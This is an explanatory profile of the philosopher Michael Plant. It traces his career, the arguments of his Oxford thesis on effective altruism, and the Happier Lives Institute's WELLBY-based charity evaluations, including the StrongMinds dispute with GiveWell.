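# Michael Plant: from an Oxford doctorate on effective altruism to the Happier Lives Institute

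## Who is Michael Plant, and how did he come to study happiness?

Michael Plant is a British moral philosopher who studies what happiness is, how to measure it, and which charities increase it most for a given sum of money. In 2019 he founded the Happier Lives Institute (HLI), a research charity that compares charities in this way, and he still directs it. He is also a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, an interdisciplinary group at Harris Manchester College. The centre's *Annual Report 26* describes it as the publishing hub of the World Happiness Report, the yearly ranking of countries by how people rate their lives.

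Nearly everything on record about Plant's early career comes from him or the organisations he works for. The accounts agree on the outline but differ on a few details.

### School, Parliament and the LSE

Plant dates his interest in happiness to the age of 16, which would be around 2005, and a CNBC profile from April 2025 gives the same age. He told the interview site Thought Economics that it began with an ethics lesson, where he came across utilitarianism, the theory that we ought to do whatever maximises happiness. This seemed to him to be much of the truth, though he was not sure it was all of it. A profile in the magazine Prospect traces his interest to a school project on whether money brings happiness, before which he had probably been heading for investment banking. Both accounts may well be true.

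He read philosophy at St Andrews and took a first-class degree, according to his biography on the Happier Lives Institute website. In an interview that the University of Oxford published while he was a doctoral student, Plant said he arrived as a generalist, drifted towards moral philosophy and became a utilitarian. He then went to work for the Conservative MP Michael Fallon as a researcher and speechwriter. The idea was to find out what governments could do to make the world happier, and he concluded that the answer was "not much". (His author page at The Conversation does record a speech on shipping policy with some good puns in it.)

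Plant then took a postgraduate degree at the London School of Economics to learn more of the science, finishing one mark short of a distinction. After that he tried to set up a consultancy that would teach organisations how to "nudge" their employees into being happier, but it never got going. The Conversation lists 2015 beside the LSE, but Plant was already working on the consultancy by the spring of that year, so the degree probably ended earlier.

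### Hippo

Plant's next venture lasted longer. In spring 2015 he looked for a phone app that would help people become happier, found none he thought adequate, and decided to build one. He named it Hippo and liked to describe it as a FitBit for the mind. The phone would buzz at random moments, the user would enter what they were doing, thinking and feeling, and the app would chart the answers to show which parts of the week made them happy or miserable. Later versions were supposed to suggest something to do about a low score, such as phoning a friend or going for a walk, and to learn from the user's response which suggestions worked.

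In the Oxford interview, Plant cited two findings from psychology to explain why people might need an app to tell them what they enjoy. The first is hedonic adaptation: people get used to most changes in their lives, good and bad, so the changes affect their happiness for less time than one would think. He noted that for disability, studies find anything from partial to near-total adaptation. The second is that people are bad at forecasting their own feelings. They predict their first reaction to an event fairly well, but overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Memory does little to correct the error, because people remember the peaks and endings of an experience better than the rest of it, and tend to forget what they had predicted. If both findings hold, the way to learn what makes someone happy is to ask them at the time and record the answer.

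Plant used to spend most of his weekends with the army reserve, and always came away convinced that he had enjoyed it. Then he recorded how he felt during one of them. He told Prospect that the total came to about four out of ten, and he did not go back.

Hippo went badly. Plant could not code, and his co-founder, an Android developer with a full-time job elsewhere, worked on the app in spare hours in exchange for notional equity. A high-street bank had expressed interest in a trial with its staff, but it had stopped replying by the time there was something to show, nine months later. Testers said they liked the idea and then stopped using the app. The random notifications, on which the design depended, never worked properly. Plant nonetheless pitched Hippo to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator in autumn 2016, and thought about dropping out of his doctorate if the money came through. He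 gave up in October 2017. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as MichaelPlant, he sums up the episode as having "failed to start a start-up". He seems to have been bothered most by never finding out whether the idea was any good, since the team never finished building what they meant to test.

### Oxford, Singer and Greaves

Plant was also a doctoral student for most of the time Hippo existed. He began a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in moral philosophy at St Cross College in September 2015, and his thesis is dated August 2019.

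In his doctoral thesis, *Doing Good Badly?*, Plant (2019) thanks two primary supervisors, Hilary Greaves and Peter Singer, though some podcast notes mention only Singer. He also thanks Frank Arntzenius and William MacAskill, who stood in during two periods when Greaves was on leave. Greaves is an Oxford philosopher who works on population ethics, the question of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and was the first director of the university's Global Priorities Institute. Singer had no post in the Oxford philosophy department and so, as Plant puts it, had only a moral obligation to help.

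Singer is much the more famous of the two. The host of an Oxford lecture by Singer (2015) introduced him as a utilitarian who began at Oxford with a BPhil and now held chairs at Princeton and Melbourne, and said that some people call him the most influential living philosopher. He is best known for the book *Animal Liberation* and for an argument about global poverty. If you walked past a shallow pond where a child was drowning, you would be obliged to wade in, even if it ruined your expensive clothes. Singer holds that people in rich countries have much the same obligation to people they could save by giving to charity.

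In 2017 Plant also took a part-time job as Singer's research assistant. Singer was planning a book on overpopulation, a subject Plant had come to largely by chance in his own thesis. Plant was helping to write the book, according to his HuffPost author note from those years. The first two years of his doctorate had been shaky, and the job offer made an academic career look more plausible just as Hippo was running out of people. Plant still argued in his thesis chapter on population that Singer's combination of views on the subject was very unlikely to be right. They seem to have stayed on good terms, since the Happier Lives Institute lists Singer among its academic advisers.

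In an essay written after the Happier Lives Institute's first five years, Plant names three people who inspired him. Two are the early utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who made happiness the goal of morality and of government. The third is Singer, whose arguments persuaded him that people who can afford it ought to give some of their money to effective charities, though he admits he barely acted on this. When the Oxford interviewer asked which works had influenced him most, he put Mill first, but he sides with Bentham against Mill's view that some pleasures are higher than others. Plant does not think it matters where a pleasure comes from, and sees no obvious reason to rank the happiness of Beethoven fans above that of Justin Bieber fans.

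### Effective altruism and the missing measure

The thesis has a subtitle, *Philosophical Issues Related to Effective Altruism*, and its main title turns round that of MacAskill's 2015 book *Doing Good Better*. Effective altruism is a movement, with several moral philosophers among its leading figures, that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how given resources can do the most good. Its members usually compare the world's problems on three counts: how large the problem is, how much of it extra effort would solve, and how few people are already working on it. According to Plant's thesis, this process had yielded three top priorities by the late 2010s:

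- helping the world's poorest people, either by saving lives with cheap medical treatment or by relieving poverty itself
- preventing global catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an artificial intelligence that escapes human control
- ending factory farming

The case for the second priority often draws on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all of those lives, so even a small reduction in its probability could be worth a great deal. This argument assumes that it is good for additional happy people to exist, which Plant has long doubted. In the Oxford interview he said he did not think it good to be born, because nobody is worse off for not having been born, and that this focused his attention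 on living people. On his view, preventing extinction would still save everyone alive at the time, but much of the extra value that longtermists see in it would shrink or vanish.

That leaves the first priority, where Plant noticed something odd. In their 2015 books on effective altruism, Singer and MacAskill both wrote as if happiness were what ultimately mattered, and both drew on studies of it. But they recommended charities using other measures, mainly income and the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts years of life weighted by the person's health. So did GiveWell, the charity evaluator that was the source of most of their recommendations. Plant says nobody had used the research on happiness to work out which charities produce the most of it per pound.

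Plant himself makes the claim to be first, but it is narrow and looks fair. Social scientists had been surveying people's happiness for decades, and by Plant's count had produced about 170,000 books and articles on it in 15 years. The British government had been collecting such data since 2010. But no one had applied this work to the question of where to give. Plant did so in his thesis, where he estimated that treating mental illness in poor countries might compare well with the charities effective altruists favoured. He founded HLI because the job was too big for one person.

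### How to count happiness

Social scientists use surveys to measure subjective wellbeing, which is how people rate their own feelings or lives. To measure feelings, researchers ask people how good or bad they feel right now, or how they felt during each part of yesterday. To learn how people judge their lives overall, they typically ask how satisfied people are with their life nowadays, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), and call the answer life satisfaction. The two kinds of rating can differ, because someone can be miserable but proud of what they have achieved.

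Plant cares more about feelings than about life satisfaction. By happiness he means the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, and he has joked that life satisfaction measures how smug people are. Yet most of his work uses life satisfaction because there are far more data on it. The question takes under 30 seconds and fits into any survey, while taking someone through the whole of the previous day to record their feelings takes about 40 minutes. Plant therefore treats life satisfaction as a stand-in for happiness, though it is a rough one. His thesis cites a moderate correlation of 0.38 between individuals' life satisfaction and the balance of their feelings.

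To compare charities, he also needs a unit, and he uses the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is one point on a 0–10 scale, for one person, for one year. The total is the change in points multiplied by the number of years it lasts, added up across everyone affected. A person who goes from 7 to 8 for a year gains one WELLBY, as does a person who gains half a point for two years (0.5 × 2 = 1).

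If a charity spends $200 per person to raise life satisfaction by half a point for two years, it produces one WELLBY for $200. If a second charity spends $1,000 per person to raise it by a full point for two years, it produces two WELLBYs at $500 each. People choosing a programme for themselves should pick the second, but a donor should pick the first, because the same $1,000 would help five people and produce five WELLBYs instead of two. This calculation assumes that half a point means the same amount of wellbeing for all five people, an assumption Plant spends much of a long thesis chapter defending.

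In 2021 the British Treasury approved the WELLBY for appraising government policy. The unit also helps show how much ordinary events affect people. In the five-year essay, Plant reports that a doubling of income is associated with a rise of about 0.2 points in life satisfaction, and a diagnosis of depression with a fall of about 0.7. The causal effects may be smaller. Taken at face value, these figures mean a person would need five years on double the income to gain one WELLBY, and would lose one in about seventeen months of depression.

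## What did his Oxford doctoral thesis argue?

In his thesis, Plant questions an assumption shared by many people who want their donations to do as much good as possible, that few things do more good than saving a life. He then asks whether relieving poverty is the best way to make people happier, and critically examines the method effective altruists use to rank the world's problems. He rarely argues that a moral theory is true. Instead, he assumes one and works out what follows, so a reader who rejects the theory can usually reject the conclusion too. Despite the title, he stops short of saying that effective altruists have been doing good badly.

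### What does a person lose by dying?

Effective altruists who want to save lives often give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets to stop children, mostly under five, from dying of malaria. GiveWell estimated at the time that this cost about $4,500 per life saved. How much good it does to save a two-year-old depends on how bad it is to die at that age, and philosophers disagree about this.

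According to deprivationism, death is bad for someone to the extent of the wellbeing they would otherwise have had. Suppose you can save either a 2-year-old or a 20-year-old, and whoever you save will live to 70 with one unit of happiness per year. The toddler would lose 68 units by dying and the 20-year-old would lose 50, so on this view you should save the toddler.

Many people feel that this gets the order wrong. The time-relative interest account, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan defends, starts from the same losses but discounts them more when the person has a weaker psychological connection to their later self. A toddler has few of the memories, preferences and character traits they will have as an adult, so the discount is large, though nobody knows exactly how large it should be. If you count 25% of the toddler's loss and 90% of the 20-year-old's, you get 17 units against 45, and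 the 20-year-old comes first. If you instead count 70% of the toddler's loss, the toddler comes first again, by 48 to 45.

Epicureans would score both deaths at zero. They hold that death is not bad for the person who dies and that living longer has no value in itself, so they would save a life only for other reasons, such as sparing the parents' grief.

Plant's main objection to the time-relative account is that donors cannot use it until someone settles the size of the discount. He also shares Greaves's deeper doubt that the account may describe how upset we feel about deaths at different ages rather than how bad those deaths are. He still considers it because people reason this way. GiveWell staff told him the account was part of why they valued saving under-fives less than saving older people.

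A donor also has to compare bednets with everything else the money could buy, and here it matters whose wellbeing counts. Totalists think the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so additional happy lives count in its favour. A totalist who accepts deprivationism should probably try to prevent human extinction instead. On some deliberately cautious assumptions, Plant calculates that $10,000 spent this way would create 700 future lives, against two children saved with bednets. (His own inputs give 70, but extinction still wins easily.)

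On a person-affecting view, the kind Plant leans towards, creating happy people adds no value, so future lives no longer count as a benefit of preventing extinction. Preventing it then costs about $9,200 per year of life saved, against $75 for bednets. Plant instead suggests campaigning against factory farming as the alternative to bednets, since many people with person-affecting views still think it bad to create miserable lives. He reckons that such a campaign could spare about 150 years of farm-animal life for the $75 that bednets need to save one human year. The estimate he cites, 0.56 animal-years per dollar, gives 42 years, and its range of uncertainty includes the possibility that the campaigns do harm, so it is weak evidence for choosing them over bednets.

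For a person-affecting Epicurean, bednets prevent only grief. Plant estimates the value of preventing it at about one WELLBY per $1,000, several times less than he thinks the same money would achieve by treating depression. He draws the modest conclusion that saving children is not *obviously* the best option on any of these views, and he supports it more convincingly for some views than for others.

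### The meat-eater problem

Plant also considers how saving a person's life affects animals. Singer believes that you must rescue the child from the pond and that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes. Plant argues that these beliefs are hard to reconcile, because most of the people you might rescue eat meat.

Plant begins with the example of a drowning dictator who will torture thousands if rescued. Few people think you would have to save him. Plant explains this with the principle that nobody is required to prevent something bad if doing so will bring about something worse. If the suffering the average stranger causes by eating meat outweighs his own happiness, the principle implies that nobody is required to save him either.

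An American who got all of their recommended protein from chicken would eat about 83 birds a year. Each bird lives for around seven weeks, so every year of human life requires nearly 11 years of chicken life, which Plant rounds down to 10. He compares an ordinary hour of his own life, which he finds mildly pleasant, with an hour in a crowded shed among birds whose legs can barely carry them. He judges the hour in the shed to be at least as bad as his ordinary hour is good. If so, a meat eater causes about ten times as much unhappiness as the happiness they experience.

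Avoiding this conclusion by changing only one assumption would require a large change. People would have to be more than ten times as happy as the chickens are unhappy, or the chickens' suffering would have to count for less than a tenth of ours. Alternatively, lab-grown meat would have to replace farming very soon, because a 30-year-old with 40 years to live would cause enough suffering by eating chicken for four years to cancel out all his remaining happiness.

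But Plant concedes that several modest corrections can together make it slightly better to save the stranger. This happens if people are three times as happy as chickens are unhappy, animal suffering counts for half as much as ours, and laboratory meat takes over in 20 years. His comparison between his own mood and a chicken's is also guesswork, though he replies that anyone who condemns meat eating because of the suffering has already made a similar guess. Plant himself is most inclined to doubt the assumption that creating an unhappy life is bad. Without that assumption, the problem disappears, along with much of the case against factory farming.

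A different reply draws on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who argues that small harms to many cannot always add up to outweigh a large harm to one. Perhaps, then, no number of short, miserable chicken lives should count against a human death. For Voorhoeve, the smaller harm counts if you could permissibly spare yourself from it instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Plant asks whether you could refuse to spend seven weeks in a coma, roughly the lifespan of a broiler chicken, if it would save a stranger's life. He thinks you could, so the chickens' suffering is large enough to count. He admits this argument is not decisive, and it seems to be the one a defender of the rescue principle could most easily dispute.

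Plant later published the argument as *The Meat Eater Problem* (2022) in the Journal of Controversial Ideas. By his account, a 2016 piece by Weathers had already addressed the subject, concluding that farmed animals might be happy and that saving lives is good even if they are not. The argument is weaker for bednets than for rescuing someone from a pond in a rich country, because people in poor countries eat much less meat. For bednets, it supports only the claim that counting the animals lowers the value of saving a life by some amount.

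### Saving lives on a crowded planet

People who worry about overpopulation often think it is good to save lives and also good to prevent births through family planning. Plant, building on work by Greaves, shows how hard it is for a totalist to believe both.

Suppose a 30-year-old has 40 happy years left, worth 40 units to him. For a totalist, preventing births is good only if an extra person harms everyone else by more than the happiness that person enjoys, which over 40 years means more than 40 units. Saving the 30-year-old also spares others two units of grief, since people would mourn him but not a person who was never born. Saving him is therefore bad if the harm is greater than 42 units. Both policies are good only if the harm is between 40 and 42 units, and even then neither does much good.

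This is the combination of views that Plant thinks Singer is very unlikely to be right about. Singer's charity recommends both kinds of programme, and he told Plant that he accepts totalism, with reservations. On a person-affecting view, the gap is far wider, because the happiness an unborn person would have had does not count. Either way, Plant thinks nobody knows whether the world has too many people or too few, so nobody knows how much good either policy does.

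### Can people report their own happiness?

The second part of the thesis is about improving lives, and Plant first has to show that surveys can measure happiness. Economists have doubted this since at least 1932, when Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can look into another person's mind to compare satisfactions. Plant replies that psychologists routinely measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence and personality, by checking whether the results match what they would expect.

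A good measure has to be reliable, so that it gives similar results in similar circumstances, and valid, so that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bathroom scales that show a random number are not reliable. Working scales are reliable but are not a valid measure of height.

Life satisfaction measures are reasonably reliable. When researchers ask people the same question twice within two weeks, the answers correlate at between 0.5 and 0.7, and social scientists usually want about 0.7. The case for validity rests on many small findings that, together, would be unlikely if the answers were meaningless. People who report being happier smile more with their eyes, and their friends rate them as happier. In one study, the least happy fifth had 32% more of the stress hormone cortisol than the happiest fifth. In Finland, answers about life satisfaction predicted suicide rates 20 years later.

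The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron object that social scientists choose the questions for these measures using statistical methods, when they should use a theory of wellbeing. One popular questionnaire asks people whether they feel alert but not whether they feel serene. Plant accepts the objection but doubts that better questions would change many priorities, and notes that the objection does not apply to measures with a single question. He is less sure that one person's point on the scale equals another's, a problem he returned to after the doctorate.

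If the surveys do work, their results differ from health economists' picture of what makes people unhappy. To set the weights in a QALY, researchers ask the public how many years of life they would trade to avoid a condition. People would give up about 15% of their remaining years to be cured of some difficulty walking, and about the same to be cured of moderate anxiety or depression. But in a study by Paul Dolan and Robert Metcalfe, anxiety or depression was associated with a loss of life satisfaction ten times as large as the loss associated with difficulty walking, and a loss in daily mood 18 times as large.

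Plant's explanation is that a walking stick is easy to picture, and people forget that they would adapt to it but not to depression. A donor who relies on QALYs will therefore undervalue treatment for mental illness.

### Therapy against cash

Plant had already tried to put a price on such treatment in *Cause profile* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about mental health. It compares two charities. StrongMinds provides group therapy to women with depression in Uganda, and GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households in Kenya. In WELLBYs, his sums come out as follows:

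| | GiveDirectly | StrongMinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in life satisfaction per person | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| People who benefit | 5 (a household) | 1 |
| How long it lasts | 1 year | 4 years |
| Total gain | 1.5 WELLBYs | 0.8 WELLBYs |
| Cost | $750 | $102 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 2 | about 8 |

So therapy looks four times as cost-effective as cash. That advantage comes entirely from the row on duration. If both benefits lasted one year, or both lasted four, the charities would be almost equally cost-effective.

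Plant had some grounds for the difference. A three-year study found that people who had received cash owned 40% more than people in distant villages but did no better on an index of psychological wellbeing. But the four years for therapy come from a British trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, a different treatment in a very different place. Nobody had directly measured StrongMinds' effect on life satisfaction, so he also had to infer the 0.2 points.

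He also worried that giving people cash makes their neighbours less satisfied. One 2015 paper found that the neighbours' loss more than offset the recipients' gain, while GiveWell reported that newer, unpublished research had found no such harm. The question matters more for the deworming charities GiveWell recommended, which it rated at between 5.5 and 18.3 times as cost-effective as cash, almost entirely because dewormed children earn more as adults. Those charities are more cost-effective than StrongMinds if extra income does not hurt the neighbours, but less cost-effective if the harm cancels out the gain.

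In the thesis, Plant concludes that StrongMinds is roughly as good as GiveWell's best charities at improving lives. This is a first estimate, and there was some evidence against it. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Improving mental health and happiness* reports that Giving What We Can evaluated another mental health charity, Basic Needs, in 2016 and judged it promising but less cost-effective than GiveWell's choices.

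Comparing therapy with bednets was even harder, because the result depends on the neutral point, the life satisfaction score from 0 to 10 that is no better or worse than being dead. Average life satisfaction in Kenya was 4.4. If the neutral point is 4, a child saved there gains 0.4 points a year for 60 years, or 24 WELLBYs. At the $3,500 per life that Plant used in the post, that is about 7 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly less than therapy. With a neutral point of 3, bednets produce 24 per $1,000. If it is 5, the middle of the scale, saving the child counts as harm. Plant did not know where the neutral point lies and declined to say which intervention was better.

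### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Effective altruists had largely overlooked mental health, which led Plant to examine how they choose their priorities. Their usual framework scores a problem on its scale, its solvability and its neglectedness. MacAskill defines these so that they multiply together:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

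For example, solving 1% of a problem might produce 10,000 WELLBYs, and 1% more money might solve 0.1% of it. If the world currently spends $10 million on the problem, an extra dollar raises spending by 0.00001%. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.01 WELLBYs per dollar, or one WELLBY for every $100.

The middle number is the difficult one, because to know how much of a problem extra money would solve, you need to know what the money would pay for and how well that works. Effective altruists had presented the framework as a way to compare whole problems before estimating the cost-effectiveness of particular solutions. Plant argues that this is possible only when you can say something about all the solutions at once. You can drop a problem if nothing will solve it, if other people will solve it anyway, or if it is tiny. He compares this to ruling out a whole country for a holiday because it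 has a dictator, or because they speak French there.

For the problems that remain, he thinks judging the problem differs very little from judging its solutions. The formula is correct, but it only breaks the answer into parts, and those parts are no more reliable than the estimates behind them. He therefore finds the framework less illuminating than he had hoped.

MacAskill had already called the framework a heuristic, and warned that some excellent opportunities lie in areas it would rank low. That seems a fair defence, since a rough guess about solvability can be useful when nobody has yet costed the solutions, and it may show which ones to cost first. Plant used the framework in much the same way. In his mental health post, he covers scale and neglectedness as background, then says that cost-effectiveness is what really matters.

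He proposes "cause mapping" instead of a shortcut. This method breaks the search into steps and lists the possibilities at each one. When he applies it to happiness, he adds three options to poverty and mental health: pain relief, drug policy reform and resilience lessons for schoolchildren. These were leads to investigate, and StrongMinds was the only new option he had time to cost.

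## How did the Happier Lives Institute begin, and what has it done?

Plant could not estimate the cost of all these options alone, and by the time he finished the thesis he had help. In April 2018 he gave a talk on measuring wellbeing at an effective altruism conference in the Netherlands, and a group of "welfare warriors" formed on the spot. That October, volunteers at a conference in London began to talk seriously about starting an organisation. These dates come from an update the Happier Lives Institute (2020) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Justus Baumann became the first paid member of staff in April 2019, and the website opened in June.

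Plant's launch post for the Happier Lives Institute gives three beliefs behind the project: that we should do the most good we can, that happiness is the only thing that matters in itself, and that surveys can measure it. Anyone who accepts all three should want to know what raises reported happiness most per dollar. The second belief is the most contentious, because it makes health, justice and equality valuable only so far as they make people happier. But people who reject it can still use HLI's results if they think happiness matters a good deal.

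At the launch, eight volunteers were rating nearly 200 mental health programmes from an online directory to find a few whose costs were worth estimating. Plant spent the summer on Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme, which helps people start charities. Clare Donaldson, who also took part, joined him in September as chief operating officer, and Joel McGuire followed as a research analyst in January 2020.

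In 2020 the Happier Lives Institute had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time research staff. GiveWell was reconsidering how to weigh saving a child's life against doubling someone's consumption for a year, so HLI compared the two in WELLBYs. Founders Pledge, another organisation that advises donors, used the result to prioritise charities. McGuire also began a review of 38 studies on whether cash transfers make people happier, which he and two co-authors later published in Nature Human Behaviour.

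McGuire is now lead researcher. Samuel Dupret, the research manager, was lead author of HLI's report on converting mental health scores into WELLBYs and wrote many of the charity evaluations with McGuire. According to HLI's staff page, Alexandra Shearn runs operations and Ben Stewart works on data and fundraising. Caspar Kaiser, a wellbeing researcher at Warwick and Oxford, chairs the trustees. Richard Layard, one of the first economists to study happiness, became a trustee in 2024.

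### From trials to WELLBYs per $1,000

To evaluate StrongMinds, the Happier Lives Institute (HLI) starts with 84 randomised trials of psychotherapy in low- and middle-income countries, with a total of 25,363 participants. Many of these trials measured depression or anxiety rather than life satisfaction, and they used different questionnaires. HLI therefore converts every result into standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation on a depression scale is 6 points and therapy improves scores by 3 points more than no therapy, the effect is half a standard deviation.

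HLI then assumes that half a standard deviation less depression is worth half a standard deviation more life satisfaction. In its earlier analyses, one standard deviation was 2.17 points on the 0–10 scale, so this person would gain about 1.1 points.

HLI then estimates how fast the gain fades, using trials that checked on people more than once and assuming a constant rate. A gain of one point that shrinks steadily to nothing over four years averages half a point, so it is worth two WELLBYs.

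HLI lowers the estimate to allow for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find large effects. It also uses evidence on StrongMinds itself, from the charity's before-and-after data on its clients and from a trial in Uganda by Baird and colleagues (2024), which found only a small effect. HLI gives the trial 20% of the weight because inexperienced young people delivered the therapy to adolescents, while StrongMinds mostly treats adults, and because 44% of participants never came to a session. These are good reasons to discount the trial, but nobody knows whether 20% is the right weight, and it is the only randomised trial of StrongMinds' model that HLI has. HLI rates the evidence overall as low to moderate.

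Treating one person may also help the people they live with. HLI assumes that each of the others in the household gains 16% as much as the person treated, which adds 64% to the treated person's benefit in a household of five.

All this comes to 1.80 WELLBYs per person treated. StrongMinds spends about $45 on each person, so $1,000 pays to treat about 22 people and produces 40 WELLBYs. The same approach gives 7.55 WELLBYs per $1,000 for GiveDirectly, which makes therapy 5.3 times as cost-effective as cash. But the Happier Lives Institute's *How we vet charities* explains that the two figures are for different people, since therapy goes only to people with depression, while the cash goes to very poor people in general.

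### StrongMinds and its critics

The Happier Lives Institute's early estimates were much higher than its later ones. In 2021 it put StrongMinds at 12 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 24. In November 2022 it made StrongMinds its first recommendation to donors. It announced that it had accomplished its original mission of re-evaluating GiveWell's charities in terms of happiness and finding something better.

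Some readers thought this was premature. In *StrongMinds should not be a top-rated charity (yet)*, a forum user called Simon_M complained that StrongMinds had promised regular follow-up of its patients and a randomised trial, and had delivered neither. The HLI analyst who had done the 2021 evaluation replied in *Evaluating StrongMinds* that Simon_M had raised useful points but had not engaged with that evaluation. This was true, but StrongMinds had still not delivered the trial.

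A second dispute was about how much therapy helps the rest of the household. HLI had estimated from three small studies that each other member gained 53% as much as the person in therapy. The families in all three studies had a child with a serious health problem (nodding syndrome, psychiatric illness, or trauma after a road accident), and such children may depend unusually heavily on a parent's state of mind. A critic then noticed that the parents in the road accident study had become more depressed, although HLI had recorded an improvement. Correcting the error cut the household figure to 38% and the estimate for StrongMinds from 77 to 62 WELLBYs per $1,000.

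In March 2023 GiveWell published its own assessment, which went through HLI's original calculation line by line:

| | HLI | GiveWell's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After discounts for bias and for working at scale | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Multiplier for duration | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| People in the household | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Benefit to each of the others | 53% | 15% |
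| Life satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| WELLBYs per person treated | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost per person | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

GiveWell and HLI agree on the initial effect, but GiveWell's other estimates are all more pessimistic, except for cost. One of its discounts is for patients who tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. GiveWell concluded that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as GiveWell's own marginal grants, with a range from 5% to 80%. It also found the implications of HLI's figures hard to believe, since they imply that a donor should treat about 20 people for depression rather than save a child's life.

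In its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), the Happier Lives Institute (HLI) objected that GiveWell had found no new evidence and simply made seven adjustments of its own. HLI thought the evidence clearly supported 5% of the resulting reduction, and considered another 45% plausible but of uncertain size. It was unpersuaded by the rest, mainly the cuts to the household effects and to how long the benefits last.

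HLI also objected to the comparison with bednets, where GiveWell had assumed deprivationism and a neutral point of 0.5. HLI's model assumes an average life satisfaction of 4.95, another 50 years of life for each person saved, and a cost of $3,000 per life saved. With GiveWell's neutral point, bednets produce 74 WELLBYs per $1,000, before adding smaller benefits such as sparing the family grief. That figure falls to about 33 if the neutral point is 3, which would make therapy, at 62, much more cost-effective. HLI takes no official position on deprivationism or the neutral point.

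GiveWell's estimate of the benefit has held up better than HLI's earlier one. HLI now estimates 1.80 WELLBYs per person, the same as GiveWell did in 2023, and its household figure of 16% is almost the same as GiveWell's 15%. The remaining gap, between 17 and 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, is due to the cost per person, which has fallen from $105 to $45. The match between the benefit estimates may be partly luck, because StrongMinds has also cut its course from 12 weeks to 6 and now works mostly through partner organisations.

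In *Our blunders*, the Happier Lives Institute (HLI) admits it was too bold to "confidently recommend" StrongMinds as the most effective option it knew of, and calls the recommendation's original title, "Don't give well, give WELLBYs", tone-deaf. The other entries are the road accident error, the failure to run standard tests for publication bias, and leaving old estimates on the website after people had pointed out mistakes. HLI now double-checks its key inputs. It last updated the list in September 2023.

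### The present list and the outside reviews

HLI revised its psychotherapy analysis in 2023, and the estimate for StrongMinds fell. That year the Happier Lives Institute kept StrongMinds as a top charity and added the Against Malaria Foundation, leaving donors to decide for themselves how to compare saving lives with improving them. The foundation has since dropped off the list, which now has four charities:

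| Charity | What it does | WELLBYs per person | Cost per person | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongMinds | Group therapy, mainly in Uganda and Zambia | 1.80 | $44.56 | 40 |
| Friendship Bench | Counselling by community health workers in Zimbabwe | 0.80 | $16.50 | 49 |
| Pure Earth | Work with governments to reduce lead poisoning | 0.025 | $0.24 | 105 |
| Taimaka | Treatment for malnourished children in Nigeria | 5.72 | $87.21 | 66 |

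HLI rates the two mental health charities "Top" and the other two "Promising". The "Promising" charities have higher estimates, but HLI has studied them in less depth, and in its experience estimates usually fall with closer study. Pure Earth's estimate, for example, relies on studies that follow people exposed to lead, not on randomised trials. A fifth charity, NEPI, which provides therapy to men at risk of violent crime in Liberia, lost its recommendation in October 2025 after financial irregularities. HLI says no donor funds were affected.

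The psychotherapy analysis has continued to attract criticism. The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) told Gregory, a sceptic on the forum, that its estimated effect of 0.46 standard deviations, after correcting for publication bias, was in line with other reviews. One review of countries at all income levels found effects between 0.27 and 0.57, and another of non-Western countries found effects between 0.42 and 0.60. HLI then said it would not engage further, to save staff time.

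The Unjournal, which arranges independent peer reviews of research, had two anonymous experts evaluate the 2024 version. HLI describes their feedback on the work's quality and importance as strongly positive, but it devoted about five pages of its public response to disagreeing with the second evaluator. It also set out its own view of how much subjective judgement such analyses need.

The most consequential review came from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give and checks which charity evaluators donors can rely on. In *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), it decided not to rely on HLI yet. It thought HLI's charities might well be excellent, and possibly better than GiveWell's on HLI's view of what matters, but it had doubts about how reliable the process was.

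For example, when the reviewers put HLI's 2024 assumptions for Taimaka into its 2022 model of the Against Malaria Foundation, they found that bednets improved lives about as cost-effectively as HLI's top charities, before counting lives saved. HLI agreed that its analyses were inconsistent and promised to revisit bednets, but said there was too little direct evidence on malaria and wellbeing to trust the new figure. It was encouraged that Giving What We Can had called the decision "a close call".

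### The World Happiness Report

HLI's best-known work is *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025), a chapter in the 2025 World Happiness Report. Plant and his colleagues describe it as the first global comparison of charities by happiness per dollar. They collected estimates for 24 charities from four evaluators. HLI had produced 14 of these estimates, including rough calculations done for the chapter.

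A typical British entry is Football Beyond Borders, which offers football, tutoring and counselling to schoolchildren. Researchers compared 153 participants with similar children elsewhere and found a gain of 0.15 points in life satisfaction, which they assumed would last a year. With 2,401 children on the programme, that makes 360 WELLBYs. The programme cost £2.5 million, or about $8,700 per WELLBY.

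That was the most expensive of the 19 charities in the main comparison. The cheapest was Pure Earth, at about $9, a 942-fold difference. The five best charities, all in poorer countries, averaged $18 per WELLBY, while the seven British ones averaged $2,553, or 142 times as much. The British charities still look like good value by the British government's standard of £13,000 per WELLBY.

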